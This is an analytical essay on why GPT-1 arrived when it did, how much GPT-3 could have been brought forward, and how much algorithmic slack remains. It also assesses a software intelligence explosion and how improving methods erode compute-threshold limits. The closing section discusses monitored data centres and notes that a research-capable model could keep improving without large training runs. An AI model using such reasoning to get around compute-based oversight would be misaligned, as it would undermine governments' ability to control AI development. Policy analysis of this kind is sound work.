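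With the GPUs alone, image recognition would have advanced first. A single H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, could repeat AlexNet's training in under half an hour, and AlexNet's main ingredients already existed in 2008. Language models would have taken longer because attention and most of their other parts were still missing. Faster chips also do little to speed up thinking of experiments, writing code and interpreting results. But when a run takes minutes, people can test ideas that they think will probably fail. My guess is that the papers would have led to GPT-1 several years sooner than the GPUs, but that the GPUs would have done more for AI research as a whole.

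The comparison is not quite fair, because the papers contain both a design and proof that it works. To test the explanations separately, we would need to send the design and the proof one at a time. Something close to this happened between 2015 and 2018.

In 2015 and 2016, Google's language groups had enough compute to train a transformer language model, but they didn't yet have the transformer design. They used the compute for larger LSTMs and a very large translation system, and the transformer followed about a year later. Having more compute did not lead them straight to a GPT-style model, which counts against the view that a lack of compute alone explains the delay.

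Liu and colleagues then had the design and plenty of compute at their company, but no proof that the design was good for general language tasks. They used it to write Wikipedia articles. A lack of belief in its general usefulness best explains that choice, since they already had the architecture and enough GPUs.

GPT-1 showed in June 2018 that pre-training a transformer language model worked. In October, Google released BERT, a transformer pre-trained on BooksCorpus and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. Its designers made one version the same size as GPT-1 so that they could compare the two directly. ELMo had also impressed them, so GPT-1 does not deserve all the credit, but four months is very short compared with the years before GPT-1.

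The 33 months between attention and the transformer are harder to interpret. A shortage of ideas would explain the gap, but so would any of three changes over the same period. A typical machine with eight GPUs became about three times as fast, many more groups acquired one, and Google's translation models grew large enough for recurrence to become a nuisance.

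## Would an earlier GPT-1 have brought GPT-3 forward?

GPT-1 was a research result, and GPT-3 was the first GPT model that OpenAI sold access to. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times GPT-1's 8.3 × 10^19. A GPT-1 in 2014 would have brought GPT-3 forward only if someone at the time had been able and willing to pay for that much more compute.

### Where the increase came from

OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 240 card-days, on cards that each delivered about 4 teraflop/s. It trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre card. Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, assumed in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) that a V100 delivers 30 teraflop/s. At that speed, GPT-3 took about 121,000 card-days. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, card-days therefore rose about 500-fold and the speed of each card rose about 7.5-fold.

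Faster cards also tend to cost more. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a trend in which the computing speed a dollar buys grows 1.38-fold a year. That is 1.9-fold over two years, which would mean spending rose about 2,000-fold. The trend omits one-off gains from calculating with less precise numbers, which the V100 did especially fast, so 2,000 is probably too high. If spending rose between 500-fold and 2,000-fold, it accounts for three quarters to nine tenths of the whole increase on a logarithmic scale.

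Using that much compute was new for language models but not for AI. In its 2018 survey of training runs, OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, nearly half of GPT-3's total and about 1,800 times what OpenAI used for GPT-1 eight months later. The comparison overstates a little what was possible for language models in 2017, because AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play practice games against itself, which separate chips can do with little communication. But language models in 2018 could clearly have been trained with much more compute.

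### The largest run possible on 2012 cards

Epoch AI used its simulator to estimate the largest training run that the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, could have supported with an unlimited budget. The limit was 10^26 FLOP in three months, over 300 times GPT-3's compute, using 16 million cards. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion, more than Nvidia's annual revenue at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs OpenAI later used for GPT-4 cost about $400 million.

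Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe the model behind the simulator. The GTX 580 run divides the work in three ways at once:

- Data parallelism, which DistBelief also used, trains complete copies of the network on different shares of every batch. To combine the gradients, each card receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds, almost regardless of how many copies there are. The run has 1,024 copies.
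- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different cards, which pass their results along as on an assembly line. Each copy has 32 stages.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication. Each card calculates part of the result, and the cards have to combine the parts before they can go on. Each stage is spread over 512 cards.

Multiplying the three gives 16.8 million cards. Tensor parallelism is the hardest to do over a slow network, because the cards have to exchange data within every layer. Labs today usually keep it inside one eight-GPU machine, but 512 cards would fill 64 such machines.

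The result therefore depends heavily on delays, which Epoch AI had to guess. It assumed 5 microseconds to send a message between two cards, whether or not they share a machine, and 22.5 microseconds of delay per matrix multiplication. It also guessed that a card could sustain 85% of its peak speed. Most of the other inputs come from the card's data sheet. Five microseconds looks optimistic for a network of two million machines, where many messages would pass through several switches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also say that their simplifications make the results too favourable, so 10^26 FLOP is an upper limit on what 2012 hardware could have done.

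### GPT-3 on 2012 cards

GPT-3 needs far fewer cards than that ceiling. In 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, at one-third utilisation:

cards = 3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 77,000

At $300 each, that is about $23 million. The table repeats the calculation for two later cards, using the Titan X's launch price of $1,000 and Jones's figures of $10,000 and 30 teraflop/s for the V100. GPT-3's parameters, gradients and Adam averages take up 2.8 terabytes, and the last column divides that by the memory of one card.

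| Card | Cards for a 90-day run | Price of the cards | Cards to hold one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (2012) | 77,000 | $23 million | 930 |
| Titan X (2015) | 20,000 | $20 million | 230 |
| V100 (2020) | 1,350 | $13 million | 90 |

The price fell by less than half in eight years, while the number of cards fell 57-fold. The price fell so little partly because the V100 is a data-centre card with a large markup. Jones estimated that a gaming card of the same period gave about ten or more times the V100's speed for the money. But a laboratory that wanted GPT-3 in 2012 would have had more trouble connecting the cards than buying them.

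Servers and networking would have doubled the bill to about $47 million, based on an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that servers multiply the price of the chips by about 1.64 and networking multiplies the result by 1.23. The true figure would be higher, since a server costs more relative to a $300 card than to a more expensive chip. A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so the cards would need up to 19 megawatts, which would cost roughly $3 million over 90 days at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. If each card broke once in five years on average, about 42 would break every day, and each failure would interrupt a copy of the model spread over more than 900 cards.

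The software to train a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, didn't exist either. Even after GPT-2 appeared in 2019, NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* described the existing ways of splitting a network of more than a billion parameters across GPUs as difficult to use.

No research group had a budget anywhere near this. Large training runs from 2014 to 2016 usually used at most 100 GPUs, and even in 2018 OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware that had cost less than $10 million. But a big company could have afforded it. Google spent nearly $7 billion on research and development in 2012 and reportedly paid at least $400 million for DeepMind in 2014.

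### Jones's overhang of unspent money

Jones thought something similar was still true in July 2020, two months after GPT-3. He worried about an overhang, which he defined as a period when people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realised it is possible.

He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so a billion dollars for a model 100 times larger would be an ordinary bet for them. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time.

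Jones listed several things that could prevent this. Connecting 500,000 V100s is a different problem from connecting 500. GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects 100 times larger would have used up the supply. Scaling research at the time suggested that the gains would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. One commenter concluded that data, not compute, would be the limit.

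Other commenters doubted that there was demand for such a model. One could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for. Another asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already trained a model like it. Gwern answered that Google's researchers had the money and the chips, but lacked "the courage of their convictions" and did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling.

Nine months later nobody had announced a project close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and Jones called his own post "shrill". He still believed companies could afford far larger runs, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had thought.

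Jones was wrong about the speed but roughly right about the money. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million to buy, close to Jones's figure of $1 billion. The gains did not stop where predicted. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 600 times the compute at which they were supposed to end.

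Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of leading training runs, counting only hardware depreciation and energy, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Growth since GPT-4 has been slightly slower, at about twofold a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Total spending on computing is much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

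### Would GPT-1 have convinced anyone in 2014?

GPT-1 would have seemed to need a lot of compute for what it did. OpenAI listed the month of training on eight GPUs as one of GPT-1's drawbacks, because many earlier language systems trained on a single GPU. Without fine-tuning, GPT-1 answered questions about a passage less accurately than a simple program that slides a window along the text and matches words.

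Most of the tests on which GPT-1 did well also didn't exist in 2014. Among the tests that did exist, it beat the best other systems of 2018 on COPA, which involves identifying the cause or effect of an event (78.6% against 71.2%). It didn't beat them on film-review sentences, on the sentence-pair task RTE, or on MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The systems of 2014 were weaker, so GPT-1 would probably have led on more of these tests then. But a lead of a few points on small academic tests would not have justified spending $23 million.

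The GPT-1 results did contain one good argument for scaling. As the language model got better at predicting text, it also got better at the other tasks, and OpenAI concluded that more compute and data would help. The next step, GPT-2, was cheap enough that few people had to be persuaded. Training it cost about $43,000 at 2019 rental prices, according to a January 2026 post reproduced in Willison (2026). In 2014 the same step would have needed several hundred thousand dollars' worth of gaming cards, and OpenAI wasn't founded until December 2015.

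GPT-2 got attention, and within a year Google had trained a model about eight times larger. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that opinion of GPT-3 improved only after people had spent months trying it themselves. In 2022 he still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, which he now considers his most important wrong prediction. The launch of ChatGPT that November created what he calls a "Sputnik moment", and the companies rushed to compete.

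Large sums therefore followed products that people could try more than they followed papers. A GPT-1 in 2014 would not have been such a product. It could have started the sequence earlier, but somebody would still have had to pay for GPT-2 and then GPT-3 on weaker evidence than a popular product provides.

### How many years earlier?

Suppose that a laboratory had built GPT-1 in mid-2014, four years early. The date of GPT-3 then depends on how fast the compute for language models would have grown:

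| Growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years from GPT-1 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 70-fold a year | GPT-1 to GPT-3, 2018–2020 | 2.0 | Mid-2016 |
| 10-fold a year | Largest AI training runs, 2012–2018 | 3.6 | Early 2018 |
| 5-fold a year | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.1 | Mid-2019 |
| 3.3-fold a year | Cost growth of 2.4 times chip improvement of 1.38 | 6.9 | 2021 |

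The actual date was May 2020, so the four-year head start could have shrunk to nothing or survived in full.

The first row is very unlikely. OpenAI could increase its compute so fast after 2018 because language models had been using far less than DeepMind had already used on Go. There was no such gap in 2016. The largest search for network designs that year used at most 31 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 needs over 100 times as much for a single network, which is much harder to divide among chips than a search. The last row errs in the other direction, because it assumes that language models would never have caught up with the rest of AI in compute, when in fact they did.

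By late 2017, DeepMind had shown that a company would pay for nearly half as much compute as GPT-3 later used if it believed in the project. If GPT-1 and GPT-2 had been several years old by then, and had clearly improved with size, Google or OpenAI might well have trained something like GPT-3 in 2018 or 2019. That is only one or two years before the real GPT-3, so most of the head start from an earlier GPT-1 would have been lost.

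The shift could have been larger if early success had also changed the hardware. Nvidia and Google designed chips for neural networks in response to demand, and demand from language models in 2015 might have brought the V100's successors forward. But designing and manufacturing a new chip takes years, so this would have brought GPT-3 forward less than the models after it.

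## Does the late arrival of GPT imply large undiscovered gains today?

By about 2013, a group with 64 gaming graphics cards and a fast network between them had enough computing power to train GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. If a method that useful went unused for five years, other methods may be going unused now.

Algorithmic slack is the performance that existing hardware could deliver with better methods that nobody has found or used yet. The overhang Jones described in 2020 was different because companies could have closed it by spending more on a method they already had. Slack is harder to measure because nobody has seen the missing methods. A rough estimate requires knowing how often such methods become feasible and how long it then takes for someone to find and use them.

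### How many ideas are waiting?

Suppose that a major idea becomes feasible once every five years on average, and that another three years pass before anyone finds it. A century would produce 20 such ideas, which would wait 60 years in total. Spread over the 100 years, that is an average of 0.6 ideas waiting at any moment:

average number waiting = ideas per year × years each one waits = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

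The inputs are invented, but the multiplication holds for any steady stream of ideas. If the ideas also become feasible at random and independently of one another, the chance that at least one is feasible but still undiscovered is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%.

| A major idea becomes feasible | Wait | Average number waiting | Chance that at least one is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 years | 3 years | 0.3 | 26% |
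| Every 5 years | 2 years | 0.4 | 33% |
| Every 5 years | 3 years | 0.6 | 45% |
| Every 5 years | 5 years | 1.0 | 63% |
| Every 2 years | 5 years | 2.5 | 92% |

We can't tell from the history of GPT-1 which row to use. The delay was about five years if we count from the first suitable hardware, but just under two if we count from July 2016, when the last of the transformer's borrowed parts was published. And one idea is almost no evidence of how often such ideas come along.

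If each undiscovered idea cuts the compute needed tenfold, an average of 0.6 ideas corresponds to a reduction of 10^0.6, or about fourfold. But more than half the time there are no such ideas left to find, and the rest of the time the gain is tenfold or more.

If twice as many researchers all tried different things, the wait would halve to 18 months and the average number of undiscovered gains would fall to 0.3. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If doubling their number made discovery only 1.4 times as fast, the wait would fall to about two years and the average number of undiscovered gains to 0.4.

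More computing power lets researchers test more ideas, which shortens the wait between an idea becoming feasible and being found, but it also makes more ideas feasible. If ideas became feasible twice as often and waited half as long, the number waiting would still be 0.6, even though the field was finding them twice as fast. Fast progress is therefore compatible with many undiscovered ideas or very few.

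Automated research might shorten the wait far more. If AI systems cut it from three years to three months, the average number of feasible but undiscovered ideas would drop from 0.6 to 0.05. The field would find the other 0.55 in a burst and then go back to finding one every five years, because new ideas would still become feasible at the same rate. Progress would stay fast only if the discoveries made more ideas feasible.

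### How fast are methods improving now?

Researchers usually measure progress in software, which here includes training data as well as algorithms, by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. Anson Ho guessed in a February 2026 newsletter published by Epoch AI that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

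Ho's guess is higher than the estimate of about threefold a year that he and his colleagues published in 2024. His review also covers their 2025 estimate, one by Aaron Scher, and one by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
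| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because such a study needs a release date, a score and an estimate of training compute for each model. Companies now often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks soon stop being useful because the best models get nearly everything right.

One way to estimate the rate of progress is to pick a level of performance and plot the training compute of the models that reached it over time. With few models, the estimate can be far off. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

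The other way is to fit an equation to many models, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, but the answer then depends on which equation is used. Whitfill objects to their equation because laboratories differ in their methods, and Ho accepts that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". None of the estimates fully covers post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, because few companies disclose how much compute those stages use.

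A direct comparison suggests a lower rate than Ho's guess. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Ho derives a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year from this comparison and other GPT models.

Ho and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) both use the figure "10x per year", but the latter applies it to effective compute, which combines better methods with better chips and higher spending. Training compute alone has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so better methods would account for only about a twofold annual gain within that tenfold growth.

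A steady rate of improvement gives an estimate of slack, as before. If methods improve threefold a year and each gain was feasible for a year before anyone found it, the slack is threefold. If they improve tenfold a year and each gain was feasible for three years, the slack is a thousandfold. But this works only for gains that were possible earlier on the same hardware, and many of the measured gains may not have been.

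### Better models or better data?

A tenfold gain every year would compound to a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models look. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, newer forms of attention and a different way of encoding token positions, but it is still a transformer trained to predict the next token.

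One explanation is that most of the progress came from better data. Ho credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge. Training data has gone from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the skills developers want. Developers also buy training data from companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

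In September 2026, researchers published a small-scale experiment that separated the two sources of progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a 2025 model. The collections ranged from a public imitation of GPT-2's Reddit-filtered text to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful web pages. The researchers then combined recipes and texts from different years and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-1's compute.

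The models couldn't be compared by loss because they were trained on different texts, so the comparison used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

Multiplying the separate efficiency gains from better text and better recipes gives 44, but training a model with a 2025 recipe on 2025 text was only about 15 times as efficient as using a 2019 recipe and 2019 text, or 1.57-fold a year. Better text and better recipes therefore seem to save some of the same compute, even though their effects on the test scores were mostly additive.

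There are several reasons not to apply the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 to leading models:

- A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection helps it more than it would help a large one.
- Many changes to models since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs from failing or running out of memory, which saves nothing in a small run.
- The tests favour ordinary English prose. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, scored worse than the simpler text from 2019.
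- The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, so some recipes may have performed below their best.
- Both ends of the comparison are transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain leaves out the biggest change of the previous decade.

Some of the gain from data looks like slack. Most of the collections come from Common Crawl, and choosing better pages from it doesn't require new chips. A laboratory in 2019 could in principle have selected much better pages from those it already had. This kind of gain is limited, though, because people can filter the same archive only so well.

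Other gains from data could not have come earlier. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. BERT's developers could not have made that saving, because BERT had to be trained first. Likewise, a company that pays experts to write thousands of worked solutions is buying new data that no cleverer method would have supplied for free.

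*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a second explanation for fast measured progress, which is that a few methods save more compute as training runs grow. Ho thinks both explanations are partly true but isn't sure that together they account for tenfold progress a year. He notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

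### Signs of large slack

The transformer is still good evidence that large gains can go unnoticed, since a day of training on a 2012 gaming card would probably have shown its advantage over a plain LSTM. The improved recurrent networks of 2024 are a weaker example. They were also feasible about ten years before anyone built them, but the gain was modest because transformers already existed.

The people who trained GPT-2 in 2019 also missed many improvements that did not require 2026 chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and credits the fall to better algorithms. Faster chips also shorten training, so algorithms could account for a good deal less than the full 700-fold.

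People provide a different kind of evidence, because they learn language from far less text than models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million words by the age of 20. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls people a "proof-of-concept" that a learning method can work with this little data.

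Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, suggests several ways to close the gap. Researchers could find a better way to train models from scratch, or rely more on models' ability to learn from examples in their input, which already takes far less data than training does. Models could also write their own practice material. But the group says it is unclear how much progress has been made so far in reducing the data needed to train from scratch.

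The comparison with people shows that better use of data is possible, but not that better use of compute is. A learner could get more out of each sentence by doing much more computation on it, which would not help a laboratory whose chips were already busy. People also learn from seeing and acting, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The gap is therefore a reason to look for better methods, but we can't use it to estimate how much performance today's chips could deliver.

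### Why the transformer may be a poor guide

We know about the transformer's late arrival because the transformer turned out to matter. Nobody keeps a list of ideas that appeared within six months of becoming feasible, so generalizing from a famous delay makes the typical wait look too long. Leaving out ideas that are still undiscovered makes it look too short, since some of them may have been feasible for decades. We can't tell from a single example which error is larger.

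Far more people are also searching than in 2013. According to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the total staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, or four- to ninefold over the two years. If the wait shrank in proportion, three years would become four to nine months, and the average number of major ideas waiting to be found would fall from 0.6 to about 0.1.

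That calculation overstates how effective the search is, since new staff often work on products, and competing laboratories secretly repeat one another's experiments. Most laboratories also start from a transformer running on Nvidia or Google chips. If the best remaining idea suits neither transformers nor those chips, as Hooker's argument about hardware suggests is possible, more people doing similar work would be slow to find it. But Ho reasonably asks of cheap, powerful improvements, "why haven't we found these innovations already?"

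Another problem is that some methods need a lot of compute before they show their value. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, although someone could have had the idea then. An Epoch AI guest post on "Rethinking LLM Advancement" argued that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Ho describes the opposite case too, quoting Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

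The history of the transformer only partly supports them, because eight GPUs were enough to find it but not to show how large its advantage would become. Researchers today may likewise have already found a method without knowing how much compute it would save in a larger run, so an idea can still offer unrealized gains after it is found.

On this evidence, better methods and better-chosen data could very likely bring a few-fold improvement on today's hardware. It would be surprising if a field improving at least twofold a year had just run out of improvements to find. A single undiscovered idea as important as the transformer is quite possible, but the late arrival of GPT is only weak evidence for one.

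### Could AI research speed itself up on fixed hardware?

If AI systems can do AI research, they might find the missing methods, which would make them better researchers, able to find still more. If progress keeps accelerating this way without more chips or people, it is called a software intelligence explosion. Whether one can happen depends mainly on the returns to research, meaning how many times AI efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles.

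Suppose that doubling efficiency also doubles the research AI systems do each month, and that the first doubling takes a year:

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With returns of 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, but the AI systems work only twice as fast after each one, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With returns of 2, total research has to grow only 1.41-fold, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the pattern in the third row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within 41 months, so something outside this simple model would have to stop it.

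Published estimates of the returns range from below 1 to above 1. Many of them assume that software improves threefold a year. Using Ho's figure of tenfold instead roughly doubles those estimates, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. But if part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, research contributed less. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant, which would halve the returns and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

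*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists and AI researchers, turns the question into one that a company could check. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The feedback sustains itself if:

returns to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency > 1

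*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets the first term to 1 because methods and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra index point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if that whole gain came over 16 points, productivity would have risen only about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The true figure is probably lower, since self-reported gains are usually too high, but it also seems to be rising.

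The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves. With Ho's tenfold rate, the first term becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. With a productivity gain of two instead of four, the figure is 4.4% per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster now, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

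In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similarly uncertain result with a different model. He separates the range of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. A million copies of a weak model may not be able to replace one excellent researcher, and a brilliant model is little use if there is only enough compute for a few copies. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a likely range of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter.

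An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. But his model leaves out two of the main objections, that experiments need compute and that some gains appear only in large training runs.

The need for experiments could slow research a great deal even if AI researchers were free. Economists often describe this with a formula in which labour and compute have equal weight:

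research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other in research. When ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of either one limits the pace of research. Suppose both start at 1, and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term shrinks to nothing and research levels off at (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about 30 for the same case. If ρ is −1, research levels off at only twice its starting pace.

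Nobody knows the right value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labour can replace compute, but the results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill have argued that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would help most.

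An experiment reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* fits the idea that easy gains are limited. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small GPT model that volunteers had already optimised. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the fruit it can reach.

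Better agents will achieve more, so this doesn't rule out faster progress with each generation. But improving only some parts of the process has limits. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only half. Other parts can only improve so much: a program that already runs a chip at 50% of its peak speed can at most double that speed.

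Scale-dependent gains pose the hardest problem for a software explosion. As an extreme case, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers algorithms that help only with enough training compute to use them. With fixed hardware, capability would then stop rising however good the algorithms became. The paper replies that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to run them, and that with a fixed supply of chips they would look for other methods. In 2014 nobody had much reason to search for an architecture that worked well at 10^22 FLOP.

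Ho leans against an explosion because of the compute limits, but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. Forethought is more confident about data, and argues that a shortage of good examples would slow an explosion but not stop it. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper said in a piece for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

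### What better methods would do to limits on training compute

Several proposals for controlling AI would limit the compute used in a training run, because large clusters of chips are easier to detect than ideas. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement under which governments would ban training runs above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory.

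Better methods weaken a compute limit in two ways. A dangerous model that once needed more compute than the threshold may later need less, so governments have to lower the threshold. Eventually the model may need so little compute that someone could train it on a small cluster nobody monitors. Barnett cites estimates of 3- to 60-fold progress a year and concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on AI research as well.

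How long a fixed threshold lasts depends on the safety margin, meaning how far below the compute for a dangerous model governments set it:

| Safety margin | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 11 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 1,000-fold | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

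The first rate comes from small-scale pre-training experiments, where progress was slower than the 2.5-fold a year estimated for the largest runs. It may be more relevant to hidden clusters, which would be too small for gains that depend on scale. But it leaves out most of the gains from data and post-training. People could also train a small model on text produced by a large, permitted one, and so benefit from scale without a large cluster.

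The table assumes smooth progress, but a single discovery as large as the transformer would use up most of a 100-fold margin at once. The transformer's estimated gain over a plain LSTM was 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. Governments would need a wide margin to allow for undiscovered gains of this size, even if the average rate of progress were low.

They would also have to act before a dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that other countries cannot easily verify that every copy is gone. If the model can do AI research, it could keep improving methods without any large training run.

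It would be hard to write narrow restrictions on research. A limit on large training runs would not have covered the transformer paper's experiments, which used less compute than GPT-1 and looked like ordinary work on translation. An inspector in 2017 would have had to recognise, from results on translating between English and German, that this method would matter far more than the others.
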